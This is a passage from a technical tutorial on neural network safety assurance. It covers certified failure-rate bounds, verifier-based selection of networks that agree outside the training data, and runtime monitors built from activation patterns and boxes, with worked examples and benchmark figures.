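| Method | Result | Size of network | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count, Marzari and colleagues | exact rate on a grid | 2 inputs, 64 neurons | 3 to 4 hours |
| CountingProVe | interval, about 98% confidence | 5 inputs, 300 neurons | about 4 hours |
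| Branch and bound, Boetius and colleagues | certain bounds | 5 inputs, 300 neurons | 21 seconds on average |
| Regression trees, Li and colleagues | certain bounds, sometimes very wide | 9 inputs, 100 neurons | 13 to 34 seconds |
| NPAQ | within a factor of 1.8, 80% confidence | up to 51,410 parameters, binarized | 97% within 24 hours |
| PROVERO | above or below a threshold, nominally 99% confidence | almost 50 million neurons | up to 2,000 seconds |
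| Multilevel splitting, Webb and colleagues | estimate without an error bound | about 2 million parameters | 5 to 15 minutes |

Guaranteed bounds on the failure rate are now practical to compute for a controller with a few inputs, and they seem a better choice than sampling there, but sampling is usually the only option for an image network.

### Inputs that the distribution leaves out

A violation rate reflects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs only to the extent that the distribution D includes them. NPAQ gives every possible input the same weight, so most of the images it counts look like random noise. PROVERO's experiments drew inputs from small regions around known images. Neither distribution resembles the images a camera captures in operation, and both give little or no weight to most of the unexpected inputs that could realistically occur.

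This matters most when the claimed failure rate is very small. Suppose a network has a certified failure rate of one in a million under D, but one in 1,000 operational inputs comes from situations that D doesn't include. The network might fail on all of these, so its overall failure rate could be about one in 1,000. The certificate is still correct, but it has little practical value unless the share of unfamiliar inputs is also around one in a million, and running more samples from D can't establish that.

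A limited change in the distribution is easier to handle. If no input becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under D, the violation rate can't rise by more than a factor of 100, so a rate of one in a million would become at most one in 10,000. Using this bound requires some knowledge of the new distribution, and the bound doesn't cover inputs that had zero probability under D.

The best way to avoid guessing D is to sample real operational data. This is slow, because each sample needs a correct answer to compare with the network's output, and consecutive camera frames are not independent samples. It could take years to collect three million independent, correctly labelled road scenes, whereas a computer can generate that many noisy copies of one image in seconds.

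### Low rates that hide dangerous cases

An average can also mislead when D is right. In the example where N's violation rate is 1%, every violation occurs when one sensor reads much higher than the other. If the cause is a broken sensor, the violations won't be spread evenly over time. A rate of 1% might mean one isolated violation in every hundred readings, or a sensor that breaks and causes a violation on every reading for days. The second case is likely to be far more dangerous, even though the rate is the same.

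Engineers can reduce this problem by measuring the rate separately for each important condition they can identify, such as night, rain or a failed sensor. Boetius and colleagues compute such conditional probabilities to check whether a network approves people from different groups at similar rates. Sampling requires separate data for each condition. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 in all 100 conditions at once, an engineer needs about 7,600 failure-free samples per condition, or 760,000 altogether.

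The splitting methods also return the unsafe boxes themselves. For N, a list of these boxes would show the two clusters in the corners. A sampler returns individual violations, which can also show a cluster if there are enough of them.

Some violations are also worse than others. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) criticises the usual safe/unsafe verdict for not distinguishing marginal violations from severe ones, and a single violation rate has the same weakness. Measuring the rate for several limits helps distinguish them. Under uniform inputs, N exceeds 0.5 on 25% of the square but 0.9 on only 1%.

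A low violation rate offers little protection against an attacker who can choose the inputs, because one violation is enough. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be unsuitable in this situation. Violation rates can still help to compare networks. For each image, Baluta and colleagues looked for the largest size of change at which PROVERO still certified that fewer than about 0.1% of random changes altered the label. This size had an average correlation of 0.86 with the smallest change that a PGD attack needed. But a network can compare well with others and still be easy to attack, so if an attack is a realistic threat, the engineer needs a proof that covers every input in the region.

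## Choosing networks that agree outside the training data

The starting weights of a network and the order of its training examples depend on a number called the random seed, so an engineer who trains the same design with 16 seeds gets 16 different networks. All 16 may do equally well on the training distribution and still behave very differently elsewhere. The engineer then can't use test results or violation rates measured on that distribution to choose between them.

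In 2023, Amir and colleagues proposed using a verifier to measure how far the networks' outputs can differ over a region that includes out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, and discarding the networks that disagree most with the rest. The method relies on the hypothesis that correct decisions resemble each other more than wrong ones do, which they call the Karenina hypothesis after the first line of Tolstoy's novel. The method doesn't require knowing the correct outputs, so it can work where nobody can write a full specification.

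Earlier research, such as *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021), used disagreement to judge how well networks generalise. The new part is the verifier, which covers every input in the region instead of a sample.

### Measuring how far two networks can differ

The *pairwise disagreement threshold* (PDT) of two networks is the largest distance between their outputs on any input in the region. For a region Ψ and a distance function d,

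PDT(N1, N2) = min{α ≥ 0 : d(N1(x), N2(x)) ≤ α for every x in Ψ}

For networks with a single output, d can simply be the absolute difference.

To compute the PDT, the method joins the two networks side by side so that they receive the same input. It then uses the verifier to check whether any input in the region makes the outputs differ by at least α. The PDT is at least α if such an input exists and below α otherwise. A binary search over α narrows the range of possible PDT values.

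Take the running example N and the smaller network R, which lacks N's third neuron. On the unit square they agree everywhere, so their PDT is 0. Now let both readings go up to 2, and start with a PDT somewhere between 0 and 4:

- Can the outputs differ by at least 2? No, so the PDT is between 0 and 2.
- By at least 1? Yes, at (2, 2), so it is between 1 and 2.
- By at least 1.5? No, so it is between 1 and 1.5.

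The true value is 1. The search only approaches it, so the user has to set a precision at which to stop.

This is the same question as ε-equivalence for pruned networks, but VeryDiff's neuron-by-neuron comparison would probably help much less here because networks trained from different seeds have no matching neurons.

### Removing the networks that disagree most

A network's *disagreement score* is the average of its PDTs with all the other networks in the pool. Suppose three networks have these (invented) PDTs:

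| Pair | PDT |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.8 |

Network 1 scores (0.2 + 2.0)/2 = 1.1, network 2 scores 1.0 and network 3 scores 1.9, so the method removes network 3 first. It then recalculates the scores among the remaining networks and repeats. In most of the main experiments, it removed the highest-scoring 25% of networks in each round. An alternative rule removes every network above the largest gap in the sorted scores.

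The loop ends after a set number of rounds or when the remaining scores are nearly equal. Equal scores can still be high, though. If three networks each differ from the others by 5, they all score 5, and the loop stops and keeps all three. Two remaining networks always have equal scores, however much they disagree. Users should therefore also check how large the final scores are.

### Experiments on control tasks

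The main experiments used *reinforcement learning*, in which a network learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Amir and colleagues kept only networks that did well under the training conditions, ran the selection, and then simulated every network under new conditions to see which still did well.

In Cartpole, the network moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. The training platform ran from −2.4 to 2.4, and the comparison region extended to 10 in either direction. All 16 networks had learned the task, but only five did well in 20,000 test runs on a longer platform that lay entirely outside the old one. After seven rounds, the selection kept three of those five and no others. Losing the other two good networks doesn't matter much to someone who needs only one.

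In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley to reach a flag. In the new conditions, the flag was further up and the car started out rolling quickly the wrong way. Twelve of the 16 networks still reached the flag, and the selection removed the four that failed.

Aurora, which sets the sending rate of Internet traffic, is closer to a real application. Its 30 inputs describe delays and packet losses over the last ten time steps. It started sending at 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity during training, but at two to eight times the capacity in the new conditions, where the link could also store few waiting packets. Only seven of 16 networks coped. The selection removed all nine that didn't, starting with the four worst, and kept the best one. Training rewards would have been a poor guide, since some networks with lower rewards did better in the new conditions.

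Amir and colleagues' extended 2024 paper adds a task with known correct answers, in which networks receive ten numbers and must learn to add the first two. Training used numbers between −10 and 10, and the comparison covered −1,000 to 1,000. The researchers trained 50 networks and built a pool of the five best and five worst on the larger range. The selection method kept three of the five best. Leaving mediocre networks out of the pool made this test easier.

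In each experiment, removing the worst 25% of networks per round eventually left three, all of which performed well outside the training data. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the chance that three networks picked at random would all have done so.

| Task | Networks that coped | Chance for a random three |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 5 of 16 | 1.8% |
| Mountain Car | 12 of 16 | 39% |
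| Aurora, short training episodes | 7 of 16 | 6% |
| Aurora, long training episodes | 11 of 16 | 29% |
| Addition | 5 of 10 | 8% |

The Mountain Car result alone is weak evidence, but if the five experiments are independent, choosing networks at random would have succeeded in all of them only about once in 93,000 attempts, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

A further test on Mountain Car shows that the selection method improves the odds of picking a good network but can't be relied on when good networks are scarce. The researchers kept the four bad networks in the pool and reduced the number of good ones. With four good networks, a random pick from the survivors was good 87% of the time under the largest-gap rule, compared with 50% before selection. With only two good networks, the figure was 63%, up from 33%, and at least one bad network survived in 35 of the 66 pools with two good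 networks.

The PDTs support the hypothesis as a general tendency. Among the networks that the selection eliminated, pairs of good ones had an average PDT 21% to 63% lower than pairs of bad ones in all five experiments.

### Whether the verifier is needed

Verification takes the most computation. Cartpole required 48,000 queries, each finishing within 12 hours, for networks with only 48 hidden neurons. Some of this computation looks avoidable. The addition task used 2,295 queries for 45 pairs, or 51 per pair. A binary search over 51 possible values needs about six queries, so the researchers seem to have checked every value in turn.

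They also tried replacing the verifier with gradient searches for the input where two networks differ most. A search can miss that input and make the networks look more alike than they are. In 8 of 15 combinations of task, search method and removal rule, the selection failed to return only good networks. All six combinations for Cartpole and Mountain Car failed, but seven of the nine for Aurora succeeded. The paper describes the searches as starting from the middle of the region. Restarting from many points might have closed some of the gap with the verifier.

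Part of the difficulty on Cartpole and Mountain Car came from the distance function, which compares outputs only on inputs where both networks push in the same direction. This condition is awkward for a gradient search. It is also a strange choice, because it ignores inputs where one network pushes left and the other pushes right, which seems to be the most serious kind of disagreement.

Random sampling did surprisingly well. With 1,000 inputs per task and the 25% rule, it picked the same three Cartpole networks as the verifier, though it kept bad networks in some of the Mountain Car and Aurora tests. An engineer could reasonably start with sampling, which takes seconds, and then use the verifier on the remaining networks.

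### When networks agree on a wrong answer

The hypothesis fails if several networks learn the same mistake, as they may well when they share an architecture and training data. For example, suppose a third network, T, is the same as N except that its third neuron has a bias of −2.9 instead of −3. N, R and T are all correct everywhere on the unit square. When the readings can go up to 2, only R is still correct everywhere, because the third neuron in N and T, which R lacks, switches on at high readings.

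The PDTs are 0.1 for N and T, 1 for N and R, and 1.1 for T and R. The disagreement scores are then 0.55 for N, 0.6 for T and 1.05 for R. The method removes R, the only correct network, and keeps N and T, which share an error.

Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022), in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, give some idea of how often independently trained networks fail together. They trained ten classifiers of digits and ten of clothing, then used a verifier to search for a small change to a correctly classified image that would make two networks wrong at once. It found one in 49,978 of 108,000 checks, or 46%. Two wrong networks can still disagree, for example if one classifies an altered 9 as a 2 and the other as a 7, and a disagreement score would expose that. The verifier was also searching for worst cases. Still, 46% is too high to treat the networks' errors as independent.

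The 2024 Cartpole experiments also showed that close agreement can be misleading. The researchers formed all 560 possible groups of three networks and measured how much the outputs within each group varied on 10,000 random OOD inputs. The group that agreed most closely included a network that failed on the longer platform.

Evidence from language models is mixed. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tests whether a second model's disagreement can identify wrong answers. It scores each method on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Mistral-7B checked OLMo-7B, one measure of disagreement scored 0.883, compared with 0.774 for OLMo's uncertainty. When Llama-3-8B checked Qwen-7B, the same measure scored 0.625, compared with 0.823 for Qwen's uncertainty.

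The opposite problem arises when a task has more than one good solution. If most networks steer left around an obstacle and one steers right, the one that steers right gets a high disagreement score even if its route is just as safe. Amir and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and state that the method doesn't guarantee that the selected networks are correct. The verifier proves only that two networks never differ by more than a certain amount in the region, which bounds one network's error only if a bound on the other's is already known.

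All the selection results above come from the group that invented the method. Amir and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks, so other researchers can check the results.

### Choosing the region and the size of network

As with any proof over a region, someone has to describe the unfamiliar inputs in advance. For Aurora, this meant translating "a badly congested link" into ranges for 30 inputs, which takes expertise in networking. If the inputs come from another neural network, it may be impossible to write down useful ranges.

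The comparison doesn't depend on how likely each input is, and the Aurora results held up when the researchers tested two other distributions over the same conditions. But a PDT depends only on the worst input. A box of positions, speeds and angles can include combinations that never occur in reality, and a good network could be eliminated because of its output on one of them.

The largest networks in these experiments had 80 hidden neurons, and each query involves two networks at once. Comparing networks in pairs is still much easier than comparing more at once. In the 2022 work, about 1% of the queries on pairs of digit classifiers timed out with a two-hour limit, compared with 35% of the queries on five classifiers with a 24-hour limit. All of these experiments used the verifier Marabou. The method works with any verifier, so a faster one should allow larger networks, though probably not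 the image networks used in cars.

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that small errors can accumulate over a controller's many decisions. Two networks with a low PDT can therefore steer a system into very different states after a few hundred steps.

### Selection is not detection

Selection happens once, before deployment, and hopefully produces a network that does better on unfamiliar inputs. A runtime monitor complements selection by recognising those inputs when they arrive, which selection doesn't do. The monitor can raise an alarm but doesn't improve the network's answer.

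Deploying all the surviving networks together and averaging their outputs can reduce errors. On the larger range in the addition task, the three selected networks had maximum errors of 57, 70 and 85 in a sample of 5,000 inputs, while their average was never off by more than 36.

Disagreement among the surviving networks is less promising as an alarm, because they were chosen for agreeing and may well still agree when they are all wrong. Such an alarm needs networks that make different mistakes, which the 2022 work selects for.

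## Building a monitor from the network's internal activity

A runtime monitor can't compare a network's output with the right answer, because nobody knows the right answer during operation. The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists several indirect ways to notice an error. The monitor can compare the output with another sensor, with known facts such as the laws of motion, or with the outputs for earlier camera frames. These checks work for conventional software too. With a neural network, the monitor can also look at how the neurons behaved while the network computed the output.

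This method relies on the assumption that inputs of the same class produce similar activity in the layers near the output, and that unfamiliar inputs produce unusual activity. Building the monitor takes four steps and does not change the network.

1. Choose a layer, usually one close to the output.
2. Run the training data through the finished network again and record the layer's values for every input that the network classifies correctly.
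3. Store a compact summary of these values for each class.
4. In operation, compare the layer's values for each new input with the summary for the class that the network predicts, and raise an alarm if they don't fit.

The running example N has no classes, so one summary is enough. Suppose its training inputs were (0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.6). The first sensor reads slightly higher than the second in all three, and N's neurons output (0.1, 0, 0), (0.2, 0, 0) and (0.3, 0, 0).

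### Recording which neurons are on

The summary can be a set of activation patterns, as Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) proposed in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*. A pattern has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. All three of N's training inputs produce the pattern 100, so the set contains only that pattern.

Real layers produce far more patterns, so Cheng and colleagues store them in a *binary decision diagram*, which works like a flowchart. Each step checks whether a particular neuron is on, and the path ends at either "seen" or "not seen". Patterns that end in the same way can share steps, which saves space, and a lookup checks each neuron at most once.

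New inputs often give patterns that differ slightly from every stored one, so the monitor also accepts any pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ neurons (a *Hamming distance* of at most γ). With γ = 1, N's monitor accepts 100, 000, 110 and 101. To build this larger set, the software takes each neuron in turn and adds copies of the stored patterns with that neuron either on or off. It does this γ times.

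Decision diagrams become impractical above about 200 neurons. For larger layers, the monitor can track just the neurons that most affect the score of the class in question. In the last hidden layer, that effect is usually the weight between the neuron and the score. Newer monitors instead store the patterns in a plain array and use a GPU to compare a new pattern with all of them at once.

The main experiment monitored a layer of 40 neurons in a handwritten-digit classifier that mislabels 1.19% of its validation images. Cheng and colleagues report that, for γ = 0, the monitor flagged 7.66% of the images, and 10.70% of those were errors. The monitor therefore caught about 69% of all errors (7.66% × 10.70% / 1.19%), a figure the paper does not state.

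| γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were errors | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

The network gets 119 of 10,000 images wrong. With γ = 0, the monitor catches 82 of these errors and raises 684 false alarms. With γ = 2, it raises only 41 false alarms but misses 100 errors. Cheng and colleagues highlight the γ = 2 setting because it raises no alarm on 99.4% of the images and almost a third of its alarms are correct. Someone relying on the monitor for safety would probably care more about the 84% of errors it misses.

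They also built a monitor for stop signs in a traffic-sign classifier, using 21 of the 84 neurons in a layer. With γ = 0 it flagged 32.92% of the images, far too many for a network with an error rate of 3.27%. With γ = 3 it flagged 4.58%, and the network had misclassified more than half of those. The same calculation doesn't work here, because the error rate covers all 43 kinds of sign and the monitor covers only one.

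### Recording the range of each neuron

An activation pattern doesn't include how strongly a neuron is on. At (0.95, 0.05), N's first neuron outputs 0.9, three times its highest value in training, but the pattern is still 100.

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) record the lowest and highest value of each neuron instead. These ranges form a box, which for N is [0.1, 0.3] × {0} × {0}. The table compares the two kinds of monitor on three unfamiliar inputs.

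| Input | Neuron outputs | N's output | Patterns, γ = 0 | Patterns, γ = 1 | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.6) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5, correct | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| (0.95, 0.05) | (0.9, 0, 0) | 0.9, correct | accepts | accepts | alarm |
| (5, 4.8) | (0.2, 0, 6.8) | 7.0, should be 0.2 | alarm | accepts | alarm |

The box monitor flags all three unfamiliar inputs, but N is wrong on only one of them, so two of the three alarms are false if the aim is to catch errors. The pattern monitor with γ = 1 does worst, because it rejects a correct output and accepts the only wrong one. The pattern for (5, 4.8) is 101, which differs from 100 in only one neuron. Hamming distance counts every neuron equally, even though this one contributes 6.8 of the 7.0 that N outputs.

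A single box per class can contain a lot of empty space, for example if the class forms two separate groups. Henzinger and colleagues therefore divide each class into clusters with the k-means algorithm and put a box around each cluster. They keep adding clusters until another one would improve the fit by less than a chosen amount.

Boxes also ignore how neurons vary together. Suppose two neurons had values from 0 to 1 in training, but the two values were always nearly equal. A box would accept (0, 1), although nothing like it occurred in training. An *octagon* also limits the sum and difference of each pair of neurons, so it would reject (0, 1). But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. In a test on digits, octagons on one layer took 121 seconds, while boxes on four layers took 2 seconds, detected more unfamiliar inputs and raised fewer false alarms. Monitoring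 more layers therefore seems a better use of computing time than monitoring one layer more precisely, although this doesn't show that boxes are better than octagons on the same layer.

A monitor that checks several layers accepts an input only if it passes the check at every layer. Checking extra layers helped most when the network had learned only a few of the digits and the rest were unfamiliar. When it had learned most of them, checking only the last hidden layer was good enough.

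The box monitor took 2 seconds to check 10,000 digit images using four layers, while a pattern monitor took 17 seconds using one. The pattern monitor also ran out of memory when set to watch all 84 neurons in a layer. Henzinger and colleagues report building times of 8 seconds for the boxes and 48 for the patterns, but the 8 seconds excludes about 159 seconds of clustering, so the boxes took longer to build. This hardly matters in practice, because an engineer builds the monitor once and it runs on every input.

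### What an alarm proves

By Henzinger and colleagues' Proposition 1, the monitor never rejects an input that was used to build its summary. An alarm therefore always means that the summary did not contain this activity, so no correctly classified training input of the predicted class produced it. In 2018, Cheng and colleagues called this a "sure guarantee" for pattern monitors and argued that it makes certification easier because it doesn't depend on a probability distribution that may be wrong.

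The guarantee concerns only the training data and the chosen summary, so an alarm doesn't imply that the output is wrong. For example, N's output at (0.1, 0.6) is correct, and the monitor raises an alarm there only because the second sensor never read that high in training.

The more ambitious Proposition 2 applies to a summary that has *converged*, meaning that no further input from a known class would enlarge it. The monitor then accepts every correct prediction, so every prediction it rejects is wrong. But assuming convergence is almost the same as assuming this conclusion, because it means the boxes already cover every input the network classifies correctly, including inputs nobody has collected. N's box has not converged, since (0.95, 0.05) would enlarge it. For inputs from the unit square, the converged box is [0, 1] × [0, 1] × {0}. We can work this out for three neurons, but for an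 image classifier we cannot tell from any finite dataset whether the boxes have stopped growing.

To simulate convergence, Henzinger and colleagues added the test images of the known classes to the boxes and then ran the monitor on the same images. The false alarms disappeared, as Proposition 1 guarantees. The simulation is useful for seeing how many unfamiliar images a fully trained monitor would still detect, but it is not evidence that real monitors converge.

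Neither proposition guarantees that an accepted output is correct, or even that an accepted input is familiar. For example, (1.5, 1.3) is outside the unit square but produces the same neuron outputs as (0.5, 0.3), so no monitor that uses only these neurons can distinguish them. N's output happens to be correct for both. But if an image classifier processed a frog the same way it processes cats, it would misclassify the frog, and its monitor would accept the result.

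A verifier can sometimes prove a property of every input that follows a pattern. For example, if N's pattern is exactly 100, only the first neuron is on, so x1 is greater than x2 and N outputs x1 − x2, which is always the correct distance. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) looks for patterns in classifiers for which every matching input provably gets the same label. As with a robustness proof, that label may still be wrong. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) points out that most other research on patterns, including monitoring, relies on unverified statistical correlations.

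A box can also serve as the precondition of a proof. The verifier proves that no values inside the box can lead to an unsafe output, and the monitor checks during operation that the actual values are inside it. According to the 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, the verifier then only has to analyse the last few layers, not the pixels. For N, the values in the box add up to at most 0.3, so every output that the monitor accepts is at most 0.3. Such a proof guarantees that accepted outputs are safe, provided that someone can write the safety property in terms of those outputs.

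### Staying silent under small changes

Lighting makes camera images of the same scene differ slightly, even when nothing unusual is happening. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) found that these differences caused too many false alarms on a laboratory race track, and that enlarging the summary with validation data was not enough to fix the problem.

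The solution uses the interval bounds from verification. For each training input, Cheng computes the range each monitored neuron could reach if every input value changed by up to Δ, and adds the whole range to the summary. With Δ = 0.05, the first neuron's ranges for N's three training inputs are 0 to 0.2, 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.4. The other two neurons stay at 0, so the new box is [0, 0.4] × {0} × {0}.

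An alarm now proves that no training input used to build the summary is within Δ of the new input in every coordinate. For example, (0.93, 0.57) is close to (0.9, 0.6), but the original box rejects it because the first neuron outputs 0.36. The new box accepts it. A pattern monitor counts a neuron as both on and off if its range allows either. A small change could turn (0.2, 0.1) into (0.15, 0.15), where all three neurons are off, so the monitor accepts 000 as well as 100.

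Widening every box by 10% would also reduce false alarms, but it would not guarantee which inputs raise no alarm. However, the interval bounds in Cheng's method get looser with every layer. In a deep image network, even a tiny change to each pixel could produce ranges so wide that the monitor rarely rejects anything. The method therefore also lets an engineer apply Δ to a later layer's values. This keeps the ranges narrower, but the guarantee then covers small changes in those values instead of in the image.

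The same paper makes patterns more precise by using two bits per neuron, which distinguishes four levels of activity. If the thresholds for N's first neuron are 0, 0.1 and 0.3, its value falls in the level from 0.1 to 0.3 for every training input. The input (0.95, 0.05) gives a value above 0.3, so the monitor now rejects it.

On the race track, where a network chose the path for a vehicle from camera images, the new construction reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images. At ten images per second, that is an average of one false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16, which is still far too often for a car that would brake at every alarm. Cheng describes the detection rate for darkness, ice and a construction site as roughly unchanged. Some of the other monitors raised no false alarms, but they also raised hardly any correct ones.

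### Learning from the network's mistakes

The monitors described so far ignore training inputs that the network gets wrong. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) builds a second set of boxes from these inputs. The monitor accepts an input whose values lie only in the boxes for correct decisions. It returns "uncertain" if the values lie in both kinds of box, and rejects the input otherwise.

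If a monitor gives many uncertain verdicts, its boxes may be too large, which smaller clusters would fix. Or the network itself may not separate its correct decisions from its mistakes, and then no choice of boxes will help much. An accurate network also makes few mistakes for the monitor to learn from. The digit classifier in the experiments was right on 99.76% of its 60,000 training images, which leaves about 144 mistakes across ten classes.

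Wu and colleagues measure how tightly the boxes fit by drawing one large box around all the values, dividing it into a grid and counting the cells that the smaller boxes touch. This measure is the *resolution* in the title. In their example with five points in two clusters, the two boxes touch seven of the grid's 25 cells, or 28%. A lower figure means less empty space in which an unfamiliar input could go unnoticed. But with too many clusters, each box shrinks to a single point and the monitor rejects almost everything new.

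The experiments used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs for the digit classifier, and compared 480 monitors with different classes, layers and cluster settings. Most monitors raised few false alarms but missed many of the clothing pictures unless the clusters were small. The best layer to monitor was the output layer for the digit classifier and usually the fourth-to-last layer for a clothing classifier. Wu and colleagues found no general rule for choosing the layer, so an engineer has to try several.

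### Scoring how unusual the activity is

A plain box monitor only accepts or rejects an input, which makes it hard to adjust and to compare with other methods. Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) had to leave it out of their ranking in *Monitizer*, a tool for evaluating monitors, because it has no single threshold to vary.

Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, turn the box into a score in two ways. One counts the neurons outside their range, and the other adds up how far outside they are. If a class has several boxes, the lowest score applies. For N's box, the three test inputs score as follows (the published method also rescales some of the values):

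| Input | Neurons outside their range | Total distance outside |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.6) | 2 | 0.6 |
| (0.95, 0.05) | 1 | 0.6 |
| (5, 4.8) | 1 | 6.8 |

The distance clearly separates the input that N gets wrong from the other two, so a threshold of 1, for example, would remove both false alarms. The count is highest for an input that N gets right. In the published experiments, the two scores performed about equally well.

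Many image networks apply the same small filter at every position in an image, which produces thousands of values that shift whenever an object moves. Yahiaoui and colleagues therefore record only each filter's lowest value, its highest value and the share of positions where it is active. When the network's prediction is uncertain, they average the scores for all classes, weighted by the predicted probabilities.

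Three older scores are useful for comparison:

- The *softmax* score is the probability that the network gives its chosen class. It requires no stored data, but networks are often confident about inputs they have never seen. In an experiment in the 2023 tutorial, a digit classifier gave about 4,000 of 10,000 clothing pictures a probability of at least 0.95.
- The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far the neurons' values are from the average for a class, taking into account how much they vary and how they vary together. It would notice the values (0, 1) for the two neurons that were always nearly equal in training. But it works best if the values follow a bell-shaped distribution, and they often don't.
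- The *nearest-neighbour* score is the distance to the most similar training inputs. It makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but the system has to store and search a large set of training values.

Boxes rely on weaker assumptions about shape than the Mahalanobis distance does and need much less storage than nearest neighbours. The next table shows how well each score separates familiar from unfamiliar images on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. The numbers are percentages, where 50 is what guessing would achieve and 100 is perfect separation. "Far" images, such as pictures of textures, come from clearly different sources, while "near" images resemble the training images but show other classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes.

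| Score | CIFAR-10: far, near | CIFAR-100: far, near | ImageNet-1K: far, near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 90.7, 88.0 | 77.8, 80.3 | 85.2, 76.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 89.7, 84.2 | 69.4, 58.7 | 74.3, 55.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 93.0, 90.6 | 82.4, 80.2 | 90.2, 71.1 |
| Box distance, averaged over classes | 95.1, 90.8 | 87.6, 80.3 | 95.1, 77.9 |

The box score is the best of the four on far images, often by a wide margin. On near images it is only slightly better than the softmax score, and on CIFAR-100 the two are level. SCALE, which adjusts the network's activations before computing a score, did better than the box score on ImageNet-1K, reaching 96.5 on far images and 81.4 on near ones. Boxes did better with vision transformers, a newer type of image network. For one of these, the version that counts neurons reached 82.3 on near images, against 73.5 for the softmax score.

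The choice of layers partly explains the difference between far and near images. On CIFAR-100, monitoring earlier layers as well as the last hidden one raised the result on far images from 83.5 to as much as 90.0, but lowered it on near images from 79.6 to 77.1. Earlier layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which hardly differ between a familiar animal and an unfamiliar one.

All of these results measure how well a score recognises unfamiliar images. Guérin and colleagues showed that this is not the same as how well it catches the network's errors.

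### Boxes for a language model

*LoRA-BAM* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies box monitors to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model fine-tuned with LoRA on medical exam questions. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The monitor groups the values inside this addition into clusters, puts a box around each cluster, and widens each side of the box in proportion to how much the cluster's values vary. It should accept medical questions, including reworded ones, and reject questions on other subjects.

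Widening the boxes enough to accept reworded questions also let in many unrelated ones. The researchers therefore changed the fine-tuning so that a question and its rewording produce similar values. They then set each monitor to accept about 95% of familiar questions and compared it with the Mahalanobis distance on the same model. The table gives the share of questions each method rejected. Each subject outside medicine had 100 questions.

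| Questions | Boxes | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, reworded | 3% | 7% |
| Anatomy | 55% | 25% |
| Biology | 58% | 49% |
| Nutrition | 91% | 35% |
| Law | 95% | 96% |
| Computer science | 84% | 77% |

The special fine-tuning seems essential. With ordinary fine-tuning, the widest boxes tested rejected 9% of the reworded medical questions but only 55% of the law questions. The Mahalanobis distance rejected 6% of the medical questions and 81% of the law questions. The experiments used only this one small model and few random seeds.

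They also didn't check which of the rejected questions the model would have answered wrongly. A model trained for medical exams may well be able to answer a question about anatomy.

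## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the monitor

A monitor that gives each input a score needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Before choosing one, engineers have to decide what the alarm should catch, which may be inputs outside the operational design domain (ODD), out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, or inputs outside the model scope (those the network gets wrong).

### Choosing what to detect

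Suppose the designers of the running example N intend it for readings from 0 to 2, but all its training data came from the unit square. The table shows how a perfect monitor for each target would react.

| Input | N's output | ODD monitor | OOD monitor | Error monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 1.2) | 0.2, correct | accepts | alarm | accepts |
| (1.9, 1.9) | 0.8, should be 0 | accepts | alarm | alarm |
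| (2.2, 0.1) | 2.1, correct | alarm | alarm | accepts |

N makes no errors on the unit square, but most networks make errors on some familiar inputs, and a perfect OOD monitor accepts those inputs.

A monitor's results on one detection task poorly predict its results on another. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and on detecting the networks' errors. The box monitor clearly caught the largest share of the errors, but it did not stand out at OOD detection.

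The difference can be large. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) studied a network that finds people in photographs. They fitted three OOD methods to images in which the network had found everyone, then tested whether the methods could detect ordinary photographs in which it had missed someone. The methods scored between 52.5 and 54.3 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, while a monitor trained on labelled examples of the network's misses scored 92.9.

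That comparison favours the trained monitor because it had labels that the others lacked, but an engineer who has such labels should probably use them. The trained monitor helped much less on drawings, paintings and pictures of bad weather. The network found 29.1% of the people in all these images and 34.2% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted.

For a controller, an error may matter less than its consequences. The monitor in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) predicts a small race car's path and raises an alarm if that path leads to a collision, whether or not the input is familiar.

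### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

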